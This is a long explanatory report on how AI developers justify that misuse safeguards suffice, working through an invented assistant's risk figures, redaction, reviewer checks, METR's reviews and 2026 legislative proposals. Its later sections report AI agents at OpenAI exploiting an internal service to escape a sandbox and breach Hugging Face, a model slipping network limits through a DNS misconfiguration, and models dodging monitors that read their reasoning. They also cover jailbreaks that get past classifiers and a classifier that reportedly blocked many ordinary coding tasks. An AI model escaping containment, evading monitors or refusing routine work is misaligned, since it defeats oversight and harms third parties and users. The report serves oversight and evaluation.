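The better version lets a reader who disagrees with a particular number change it and recalculate the result. Combining the limit of 0.38 with the company's 5% doubt gives 0.95 × 0.38 + 0.05 × 2.5, or 0.49 attacks, which is just within the requirement. A reader who thinks the chance of a badly wrong assumption is 10% gets 0.59, which is over it. A reader who keeps the 5% but replaces 2.5 attacks, which comes from the observed rate of 2 in 40, with the upper limit of about 8 gets 0.78, which is also over. The requirement is only for test results at the 95% level and a written defense of the assumptions, so the company has met it as written. But an approver can now see how small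 the margin is, and might request the language test before signing.

The second defeater deserves the most attention. The company multiplied the share of teams that beat the safeguards by the success rate of ordinary teams with an unguarded model. But the few teams that can beat a classifier are probably more skilled than the rest. If they are twice as likely as ordinary teams to succeed against a network, the limit rises from 0.38 to 0.76. The company could test this by having the teams that came closest to beating the safeguards attack the replica with an unguarded model.

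The limit of 65 teams in the last row comes from the same calculation. At a success rate of 0.76%, 65 teams would carry out just under 0.5 successful attacks on average, and 66 would carry out just over 0.5. An expiry condition like this is easier to enforce than a promise to monitor, because the company has already decided which findings would count against the claim.

### What the company can black out

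Publishing every detail would help attackers. The company can safely remove the questions its teams asked, the jailbreaks that nearly worked, the layout of the replica network and the classifier's settings. The calculation uses none of these, so a reader can still calculate 0.38 from 0 of 80 and 2 of 40. If the company removed either count, the reader would have to take the result on trust. The company can also say that the classifier may be weaker in some languages without listing the weakest ones.

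In its 2025 report on safeguards, Anthropic withheld proprietary information, information that could help attackers, and "preliminary analyses subject to ongoing refinement". The first two omissions are easy to justify, but the third is harder because unfavorable results found shortly before a launch are nearly always preliminary. A developer that withholds an unfinished analysis should at least report that the analysis exists and whether its results so far support the claim.

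Anthropic also kept its evidence for two of the seven criteria internal. One was threat modeling, which required a compelling case that the company had identified the ways an attacker could misuse the model. Anthropic feared that publishing these threats would encourage people to try them, which is a good reason to withhold them. But if the company missed one, test results for the others won't reveal it, so threat modeling may be the criterion that most needs an outside check.

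The contents page of Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, has an entry that reads only "[Appendix redacted]". Anthropic was right to leave the entry in, since readers at least know that something is missing. It would take little more effort to add a label, such as "This appendix describes two attacks on our monitoring system. It supports the claim that staff would notice sabotage within a day. Our outside reviewers have read it." Readers would then know which claim they can't check for themselves and whom they could ask about it.

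Reviewers who see the full text can make up for some of what the public can't see, provided they are free to publish their disagreements. Anthropic aims to have credible outsiders review its Risk Reports, and since April 2026 it has let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request these reviews and approve the reviewers. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, had access to non-public material when it reviewed the section of the February report arguing that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. People who have only the redacted report can't repeat the review, but they can learn from it that a reader with more information was unconvinced.

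The company should also keep the complete statement exactly as the approver saw it. It could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone edits a single character. An investigator who later obtains the full text could then confirm that nobody had changed it after an attack.

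## Judging whether a justification is adequate

Suppose the invented company's board hires a reviewer, hands her the written statement, and asks whether the assistant is ready for release. She has a week, so she can't rerun the tests. She can still find out whether the argument holds together, by checking five things:

1. The claim matches the requirement, field by field.
2. The company has stated every inference between its results and its claim.
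3. The evidence could have come out otherwise.
4. Somebody searched seriously for defeaters.
5. The stated confidence is no higher than the confidence in the weakest step the argument needs.

### The checks applied to the invented company

The reviewer compares the statement with the requirement. The attackers, the accounts and the model versions all match, but the time doesn't. The requirement gives attackers three months, or about 13 weeks. The company gave its 80 teams 200 hours each to get past the safeguards, which is five weeks of full-time work. If a team's chance of success per hour stays constant, the upper bound of 4.5% after five weeks becomes 11.3% after 13, and the expected number of attacks rises from 0.38 to about 0.95, above the limit of 0.5. The increase could be smaller, because real attackers would need part of the three months for the hospital's network and might run out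 of ideas after 200 hours. But the company stays under the limit only if attackers spend no more than about six and a half weeks on the safeguards, and it has no evidence that they would stop there.

Some mismatches between the evidence and the requirement are harmless. The requirement counts only attacks that were impossible with the tools available on January 1, 2026. The company counted both of its successes on the replica network without checking whether those tools would have been enough, which can only make its estimate too high.

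To check the inferences, the reviewer tries to reach the conclusion using only the statement. She can reproduce the figure of 0.38 from the two test results, but she can't extend the results from the replica to a real hospital, because the company gives no reason to think that a hospital's network is at least as hard to shut down as the replica's. She writes down the missing assumption, "A team that fails against the replica would fail against a hospital," and asks which of the company's engineers would sign it.

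Next she asks what the red-team result would have looked like if the safeguards were bad. If one team in ten could get past them, the chance that all 80 would fail is about 1 in 4,600, so the clean result is informative, provided the teams were capable of succeeding. She also asks for a list of every exercise the company ran, including the ones it left out. If 2% of teams could get past the safeguards, an 80-team exercise would produce a clean result 20% of the time. A company that ran four such exercises and reported only the best would have a clean result to report 59% of the time.

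The reviewer writes her own list of defeaters before she reads the company's full record. Suppose the company has 12, she has 10, and 5 are on both lists. The company found half of hers, so if the two searches were independent, it probably found about half of all defeaters, which puts the total at about 24. The two lists together contain 17, so about seven are on neither list. Software inspectors use the same method to estimate how many bugs they have missed. The estimate tends to be too low because both sides find the obvious problems.

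Finally, she compares the company's stated confidence with the confidence it can have in the weakest step its argument depends on. The company estimated a 5% chance that one of its assumptions was badly wrong. If its best network engineer is only 80% sure that the replica is as hard as a real hospital, nobody can be more than 80% confident in the limit of 0.38, however good the red-teaming was. Doubts about other steps lower that further.

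This ceiling doesn't apply to evidence that the argument doesn't need. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic calls unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", but grades each of the four supporting claims only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The stronger overall rating can be legitimate if the four are separate reasons to believe the same thing. A reviewer should ask how separate they are, since three of them draw on Anthropic's experience with training its own models.

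The reviewer should send the company's statement back, because the time mismatch alone could put it over the limit. The easiest fix is probably to give the teams that came closest another eight weeks. The company should do the rewriting, because otherwise the reviewer would be judging her own work.

### Who judges now

A company's internal reviewers can see nearly everything, but they work for the organization that wants to launch. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leaders decide. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them, and the board can reverse their decisions. Anthropic's August report includes a review of the misalignment assessment by Claude, the company's own model. Claude may well spot gaps in the reasoning, but its opinion would be worth little if it were misaligned, which is the possibility the assessment examines.

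Few AI companies have the internal checks common in other risky industries. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), written for the research organization SaferAI, examined twelve companies' published frameworks. Only Anthropic documented a position similar to a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors.

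| Who judges | What they see | Independence | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and board committee | The full internal report on safeguards | Staff who advise their own leaders, and company directors | Leaders decide; the board can reverse them |
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Everything | None from the company | They decide |
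| Google DeepMind's governance body | The safety case | None from the company | General release waits for its approval |
| METR's team at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see | A nonprofit, present by agreement with Anthropic | None, but it can publish |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Whatever the developer shares | A government body | None |
| Contract red-teamers | The guarded model, and sometimes its design | The developer pays them | None |

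CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes concerns among researchers that leading companies could influence outside reviews by controlling what reviewers see and restricting what they publish. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on October 15, 2026, Anthropic said it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff now have company hardware, office space and internal tools. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture.

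According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the METR team can't see customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers or the architecture of the models, although Anthropic says it will generally try to share architecture details when the stakes justify it. If METR thinks Anthropic has redacted too much, it can say so publicly without revealing the content. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. It admits that the parallel is imperfect, and the biggest difference is probably that a bank can't ask its examiners to leave.

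Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that external evaluators should work inside the company. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behavior, says that outsiders who see only the final version of a model, shortly before release, miss harm that can occur while the company is using the model internally. It says they also can't judge the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every deployment. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it is taking steps to become an embedded evaluator. For a requirement about what customers can do with a product, the final version is still the right thing to test, but an outsider who sees only that version can't check whether the developer left out three bad exercises.

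Some reviewers test the safeguards themselves. METR's *Updates* page lists two such exercises in 2026, in which staff spent three weeks attacking the internal systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents. At both companies, they found new vulnerabilities that they would have been very unlikely to find by reading a report.

### METR's review of Anthropic's August report

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. For its first review, Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents, written answers to questions, and interviews with key employees. In March 2026, METR (2026) published separate reviews of two versions of a report on Claude Opus 4.6 and explained how the reviews differed. Naming the exact version matters because a developer can revise its argument while the reviewer is still reading it.

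In its review of the February 2026 Risk Report, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk from automated research. For the review, METR read five passages missing from the public version, read a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

METR returned to the same subject in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026). The review covers the risk that AI systems speed up AI research faster than anyone can manage the consequences. This risk differs from misuse, but a reviewer of misuse safeguards would face the same problems. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but disagreed about the early warning threshold, which it thought those models had plausibly already crossed.

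The two findings are compatible, because a threshold like this is meant to trigger stronger precautions before the risk becomes high. A developer can be right that no catastrophe is imminent and still have failed to notice that it crossed its own threshold. If it notices three months late while the risk is low, it may be just as late at the next threshold, when the risk is no longer low.

METR published its main evidence the same day, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarizes the findings. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. It also estimated that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

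Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling of the pace of progress. An interval from 1.3 to 3 doesn't show whether the pace has doubled, so the verdict depends on whether the developer has to show that the threshold was crossed or that it wasn't. Under the "could not rule out" standard that Anthropic used for ASL-3, an estimate centered on a doubling should count as crossing the threshold. If the developer waits until the whole interval is above 2, it will probably act late.

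METR was fairly open about its own confidence. It said it was "plausible" that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had been crossed, but gave no probability. It put a wide range around its estimate and said that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, about which both its researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who described the assessment as her colleagues' work, went further. She wrote that the threshold looked already crossed, based on her reading of the assessment and of Anthropic's policy.

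Readers can't easily decide between "plausible" and "already crossed", because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The table helps readers see which conclusions depend on hidden evidence, but anyone disputing the estimate has to do so without most of the material behind it.

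The earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had different terms. The reviewers called their work relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Even an unused veto weakens a favorable review, because readers can't know whether they would have seen an unfavorable one. The reviewers expect different terms in future, and any reviewer should publish the terms as prominently as they did.

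### Are the companies' justifications good enough?

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the group's best practice for each criterion would score 51%.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best practice on each criterion |
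|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks, including safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |

The bottom row matters most for a sufficiency claim. It covers the step from test results to risk. Stelling and colleagues want a company to state the maximum risk it will accept, then set a measurable level of safeguard performance for each level of danger, and use a risk model to justify why that performance keeps the risk acceptable. Combining the best practices in the industry would earn just over a quarter of the available score for this step. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. A company could fix much of its governance by copying its competitors, but no competitor does this step well enough to copy.

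Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less than its framework commits it to, and that their scores reflect whether a commitment is present rather than how good it is. The scoring also involves judgment, although they publish their reasons for all 780 scores. They accept that low marks may be natural in a field this young. A developer could add that its real evidence is in system cards and internal reports rather than in its framework. That is a fair reply to the overall score, but less so to the score for risk tolerance, because evidence elsewhere can't show that risk is below an acceptable level the company hasn't written down.

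In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue more broadly that companies treat the results of their assessments as facts about the model, even though a test can show that a model has an ability but never that it lacks one. All three write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. They reviewed five frameworks published between December 2023 and March 2025 and inserted the words they thought companies had left out. Where Anthropic wrote that its ASL-2 standard "is appropriate" for its current models, they added "we believe", and where Google DeepMind described models that "pose" risks, they added "we assess to".

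Collman and colleagues also found a contradiction in Anthropic's policy. It required a compelling case that no unevaluated threat posed substantial risk, yet it left out highly persuasive models because the company did not yet understand them well enough. They argue that a limit on the risk from persuasion would be a valid reason to leave it out, but a lack of understanding is not.

Collman and colleagues want companies to estimate the chances of failing to anticipate, detect, and mitigate a dangerous ability, along with the risk that remains afterwards. Graydon and Holloway's objection applies here, since readers may trust an invented number too much. Collman and colleagues answer that other people can challenge a published guess, which is partly why they want one. They are right about known threats. If the company in the running example had never written down that it expected 50 teams,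 nobody could have asked what happens with 500. When nobody has imagined the threat, critics have much less basis for challenging a number, and a plan for limiting the damage would probably be more useful.

Part of their evidence is now out of date. They wrote that protections against jailbreaks tend to fail within days or minutes of release, and that there was no principled reason to expect this to change. Anthropic's public demo did fail within a week, but red-teamers later found only one high-risk vulnerability in the company's production classifiers. The companies have also replaced at least two of the five frameworks. Their complaint about unstated risk still applies to OpenAI, which does not say how much risk remains when safeguards "sufficiently minimize" it.

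Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, object to the arguments themselves. They cite a published template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence supports it. They also object to splitting a case into parts, such as one for pretraining alone, because decisions at one stage affect the dangers at another. They warn of "paper safety", where people write a safety case to confirm a decision they have already made.

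AI researchers have a partial defense. Buhl and colleagues briefly discussed safety over a system's whole life, and Feakins and colleagues accept that the testing methods are rigorous and could form part of a proper case. Barrett and colleagues also showed that the gap in the template can be filled, by writing out a fuller argument about unforeseen attacks. But with their illustrative figures, that argument supported only 17% confidence, so Feakins and colleagues seem to have found a weakness in the argument itself, not only in its notation.

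Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases if very powerful AI comes soon. Feakins and colleagues report that he also thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. An employee who has to argue that a model is safe will look for reasons to believe it, but she could report whatever she found if her job were to estimate the risk. Collman and colleagues add that competition gives companies a strong incentive to avoid an honest accounting, which might frighten investors and lawmakers.

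Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development, so the criticism applies mainly to a document written at the end. That addresses the objection about method but not the one about incentives or time. The invented company needed 299 teams for three months to test its requirement directly, and a competitor would not wait for it to finish. Greenblatt is probably right that high assurance will be rare. A developer can still write an honest low-assurance case, which reviewers can assess by the same procedure. In it, the developer would state that the evidence supports, say, 70% confidence and leave somebody with authority to decide whether that is enough.

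### What outsiders can demand

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers who sign the Code of Practice give their safety frameworks to the Commission's AI Office, so the Commission can question a margin or a measurable tier that looks too generous, but the developer proposes it first.

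California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that the law sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, and that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. This may give developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague, since a promise of "appropriate safeguards" is almost impossible to break, unlike a specific promise such as "fewer than 0.5 attacks".

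Audit requirements in Illinois are due to begin in 2028. An audit's value will depend on how much the auditor can see. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit, has proposed four assurance levels, from time-limited audits to continuous verification designed to work even if a company tries to deceive its auditors. A review of a single document, such as the one by Jurkovic and colleagues, would presumably be near the bottom of such a scale. A developer that claims to have passed an audit should state the level as well as the result.

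The United States has no equivalent federal law. Anthropic and other companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators. In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had pitched to lawmakers. The bill's main terms, relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), would require evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and let developers pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

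The payment rule would stop a developer from buying a particular verdict, but perhaps not from choosing a more lenient evaluator next time. The bill's standard for blocking a model is a bigger problem, because the government could act only against a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. This reverses the burden of proof in a safety case, since a model could go ahead unless somebody showed that it was imminently dangerous. An inconclusive red-team result would therefore favor release. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic said it would revise the bill.

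Anthropic's chief executive made a broader proposal on November 30. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation based on five principles, including required risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that the testing would be independent and that the government could block models judged unsafe. It also quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei called his text an early outline, and it has no legal force.

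OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. In it, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before a model passed each capability threshold. Anews, a Turkish news outlet, traces the idea to an essay eight days earlier by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wanted developers to agree on the monitoring improvements they would need before each threshold.

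For the first threshold, the demonstration would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. This is a sensible place to start because Astra often got past a monitor that read only its reasoning. However, this focus is narrower than "sufficient safeguards" suggests, since a developer can monitor a model reliably and still fail to stop people from misusing it.

A reviewer would struggle to apply OpenAI's proposal. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, notes that OpenAI doesn't specify how the limits would be enforced or what role governments would play. OpenAI wants to set the thresholds partly by perplexity, but Pachocki concedes that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. A model could therefore become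 much more capable without appearing to approach a threshold. OpenAI's published perplexity figures also come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. In early December 2026, the proposal was still an invitation to other developers, with no agreed standard for what counts as sufficient and nobody appointed to judge it.

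## Keeping the claim true after deployment

Suppose the teams that came closest get their extra eight weeks, none of them breaks through, and the board approves the invented assistant. The estimate of at most 0.38 successful attacks in six months may be right on release day and wrong a month later, for several reasons:

- **New attacks.** Far more people start looking for ways past the classifier than the company ever hired. Most have no wish to attack a hospital, but as *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* points out, they may share what they find with someone who does. Once every team has a working jailbreak, 50 teams would carry out 2.5 attacks at the success rate the company observed without safeguards.
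- **More attackers, or better equipped ones.** At 66 teams the estimate passes the limit of 0.5. It also rises if somebody publishes a tool that makes another step of the attack easier.
- **Model updates.** If a new version doubles an unguarded team's chance of shutting down a network, the estimate doubles to 0.76, even if the classifier works as well as before.
- **Changed access.** The sales department offers businesses an account without the classifier, or the assistant gains the ability to run programs as well as write them.

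Only the first of these is a failure of the safeguards, so a company that watches for nothing but jailbreaks would miss the others.

### A reassessment plan

The company's release statement listed some events that would make the claim expire. A reassessment plan specifies how the company will notice each event, how quickly it must respond, and what it will do if it can't fix the problem in time. The figures here are also invented.

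| What the company measures | Trigger | Deadline | If the company misses the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether jailbreaks from public forums and black markets work on the live product, checked daily | One of them gets most test questions answered | Two days to block it | The assistant stops answering cybersecurity questions |
| Signs of separate teams planning attacks, counted weekly | 53 teams | Two weeks to tighten identity checks | New accounts lose access to cybersecurity help |
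| Results of a red team that keeps working after release | Anyone gets past the safeguards | One week to recalculate the risk | The company restricts cybersecurity help to vetted customers |
| Changes to the model, classifier or access | Any change | Before it goes live | The old version stays in place |
| Age of the claim | Five months | One month to write a new statement | The company withdraws the product |

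The two-day deadline comes from the company's safety margin. If everyone has a working jailbreak, the upper limit for 50 teams is about 8.5 attacks in six months, compared with 0.38 when the safeguards work. The difference is about 0.045 extra attacks a day. The margin is the 0.12 between 0.38 and the limit of 0.5, so the company would use it up in 2.7 days if the extra attacks accumulate evenly. The release statement allowed a jailbreak to stay public for three days, which was slightly too long. The company can use the margin only once, so almost nothing will be left if a second jailbreak appears two months later.

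The company sets the trigger at 53 teams because it needs time to count and respond. If the number grows by 5% a week, and counting and responding take two weeks each, there will be 64 teams by the time the new identity checks work. If the trigger were 65, the company would act too late.

A developer needs a rule for how much testing each update requires. The Decoder reported in 2025 that OpenAI wanted to use automated tests to keep up with frequent model updates and supplement them with in-depth reviews. The invented company could rerun its fixed test set overnight for every update, but it can't hire 80 teams each time. It might repeat the red-team exercise only when an update changes the classifier or noticeably improves the model's scores on hacking tasks.

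The engineer on duty also needs the authority to restrict access alone. If the engineer has to persuade the head of sales first, a two-day deadline could easily pass while they argue. Lifting a restriction should require new evidence and the signature of whoever approved the release. Restrictions milder than a full shutdown help, because staff will hesitate less to turn off one kind of answer for a weekend. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* recommends that developers practice their response in drills before deployment. A drill might reveal that turning off cybersecurity help takes three days because two other products depend on it.

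### One month to correct a deployment

The hypothetical developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* follows three policies. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below its threshold, T. It keeps testing the safeguards for as long as the assistant is available. If a test predicts that risk will exceed T, it has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

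In the continuing tests, unlike those before release, red-teamers can spend months on one strategy, and they may search the internet for jailbreaks or buy them on the dark web on a novice's budget. The developer also buys jailbreaks whenever the price falls to what a novice might pay. If it tested only once a quarter, it would have to estimate how well the safeguards worked between tests, so the researchers recommend continuous testing, perhaps through a bug bounty.

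They call the one-month limit arbitrary, a stand-in for however long a developer cautiously expects to need. To check whether a month is short enough, they use their uplift model to simulate a sudden failure:

1. Novices begin their attempts at random times, and each one's chance of success grows with the time spent.
2. On a chosen day, a universal jailbreak appears, and from then on the assistant behaves as if it had no safeguards.
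3. Novices who are halfway through an attempt keep the progress they have made and continue at the faster, unguarded pace.
4. The simulation records how often attempts succeed over the following months, and the researchers combine many runs.

With the example settings, the annual harm rises quickly after the jailbreak and levels off at a higher rate. It crosses T after three months. A developer that notices the jailbreak immediately and takes the full month to respond has two months to spare. The month starts only when the developer identifies the jailbreak, so any delay in noticing it uses up some of those two months.

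The delay exists because attacks take time. Someone who finishes a week after the jailbreak appears has had only a week of unguarded help. We can see how much the delay depends on the settings by going back to the company's second requirement, for attackers who work alone. They make 20 attempts a year, which would lead to 0.5 successes with an unguarded assistant. Suppose the safeguards slow them down by a factor of 6, so that 0.083 succeed, and the limit is 0.15. Suppose also that every attempt lasts exactly 2.5 months and the attacker succeeds or fails at the end. After the jailbreak, the annual rate climbs in a straight line from 0.083 to 0.5 over 2.5 months, and the time until it reaches the limit is:

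delay = length of an attempt × (limit − guarded risk) / (unguarded risk − guarded risk)

That gives the company 2.5 × 0.067/0.417 = 0.4 months, or 12 days, so a one-month time limit would be too long. By the same formula, a developer that launches just under its risk limit has almost no time to respond, however slow the attacks are.

The delay is much shorter for a harm that takes days. If an attempt takes three days and the other proportions stay the same, the rate crosses the limit in about 12 hours. After three days it reaches the full unguarded level, and under a one-month policy it could stay there for nearly four weeks. The researchers agree that a month is too slow if a jailbreak lets someone cause large-scale harm in a few days. A developer facing that kind of harm can't rely on correcting the deployment afterwards. It might instead make new accounts wait before they can use the riskiest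 functions, or offer those functions only to vetted customers from the start.

The 12-day figure applies if the annual rate must never exceed the limit. If the company only has to keep the total for the year below the limit, a month without working safeguards adds a twelfth of 0.417, or 0.035 successes. That raises the uplift for the year from 0.033 to 0.068, still under the permitted 0.1. A second such month would raise it to 0.103, over the limit. The company should therefore decide before release whether the limit applies to the rate at all times or to the total for the year.

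The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try, which seems optimistic if the jailbreak is in the news. In the invented example, newcomers would need 2.5 months to finish, so they wouldn't shorten the 12 days. But if they doubled the number of attempts and nobody fixed the problem, the rate would eventually reach 1.0 instead of 0.5.

The claim that the developer will act in time is probably the weakest part of the argument, because the only evidence for it is the developer's own written policy. Several events in 2026 gave a better idea of what companies do when a safety claim fails.

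### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic had to withdraw Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals, and Anthropic removed access for everyone because it couldn't check its users' nationality. The order was an export control issued because of the model's safeguards. Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* quotes Anthropic's understanding that the government believed it had learned of a way to jailbreak the model. Access returned after about 18 days, on July 1, according to The News International's *Fable 5 returns* (2026).

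Anthropic disputed that the jailbreak justified a recall. It had reviewed a demonstration that used the technique to find a few minor, already known software flaws, and it found that other public models could identify them without any bypass. It also argued that nobody could release a new model if one narrow jailbreak were enough to force a recall. The comparison with other models is a good argument about those particular flaws, but it is less reassuring about the technique, which might achieve more than the demonstration showed.

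The two sides had no agreed trigger, since Anthropic's draft severity scale came out only when the model returned. The new evidence was that the added classifier blocked that technique over 99% of the time, but the classifier also changed the product. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that BridgeMind, a benchmarking group, saw the model's debugging score fall from 86.2 to 25.9 after its return because the safeguards intervened in so many ordinary tasks. Nobody has independently verified that result. If it is roughly right, Anthropic may have to loosen the classifier and measure its block rate again.

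### What failed at OpenAI in July

OpenAI's incident the following month involved models under test rather than a product on sale, but it shows how long a developer can take to notice that a safety claim has failed. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the full extent of its models' hacking abilities, and it relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to contain the models.

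The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, which draws on several news reports, describes how OpenAI's models found an unknown flaw in an internal service for downloading approved software and used it to reach the internet. The first escape attempts came on July 9, and the breach of Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face described the attack publicly on July 16. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that OpenAI's employees found clues in their logs on July 18 and 19, and that the company disclosed its role on July 21. Because the attack had been over for about five days before OpenAI traced it to its own models, a one-month limit that starts when the developer identifies the problem would not have helped.

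Two parts of OpenAI's case for containment had failed. The sandbox was secure only against known flaws. OpenAI did not monitor the evaluation system by default, so the lack of alarms was not evidence that the models were staying inside the sandbox.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes two earlier signs. In May, agents used the same internal service to communicate with one another in unexpected ways, and in early July, agents compromised it, which caused an outage. Either event could have triggered a reassessment if somebody had been watching for it. OpenAI might still have missed the separate flaw that the agents used to escape, but it would have had a reason to examine the service closely.

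Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold while smaller runs and evaluations provided more evidence of alignment, meaning that the models act as their developers intend. It also paused research-cluster work that let models execute code or use tools with internet access, and assessed each project before letting it resume. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said that people could not proceed until their training runs met the new requirements, "as long as it takes", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. OpenAI sensibly sets a deadline for pausing work, through its 30-minute rule, but none for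 restarting it.

The new arrangements partly failed within weeks. On September 20, a model in training got around the network restrictions through a mistake in the configuration of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI had taken more than a week to notice the previous isolation failure. This time, monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, as Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家.

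### Replaying a known escape

OpenAI also tested its new monitoring on the July incident by replaying the recorded activity. Business Today reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is good evidence that the new monitoring would have given OpenAI more than a day to stop that attack.

The replay is much weaker evidence about the next incident. OpenAI expanded its monitoring because of this incident, so the replay tested the system on a case its designers already knew. The recorded agents also couldn't react to a monitor that wasn't there in July, while a future model might notice one and try to avoid it.

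The replay is also only one case. Even if it had been a fair random test, one detection in one trial would rule out only detection rates below 5%, with 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that the monitoring catches at least 95% of escapes, OpenAI would need 59 detections in a row. September's escape is better evidence than the replay because nobody knew about it in advance. But two detections out of two would still be compatible with a 22% detection rate, and the count leaves out any escape that nobody noticed.

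A reviewer should also ask for the false-alarm rate, since a monitor that raised an alarm every half hour would have passed the replay too. The result may not apply to later models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) explains that a model is easier to monitor if it states an intention to cheat in its written reasoning. If the next model reveals less in its reasoning, the same monitor could miss an escape it would have caught in July.

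A better test would have people outside the monitoring team stage unannounced escapes of kinds the designers haven't seen, and repeat the exercise for each new model. METR is due to assess OpenAI's monitoring under an agreement reported in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, so an outside organization could do this.

### Safety cases for training, and an update that failed

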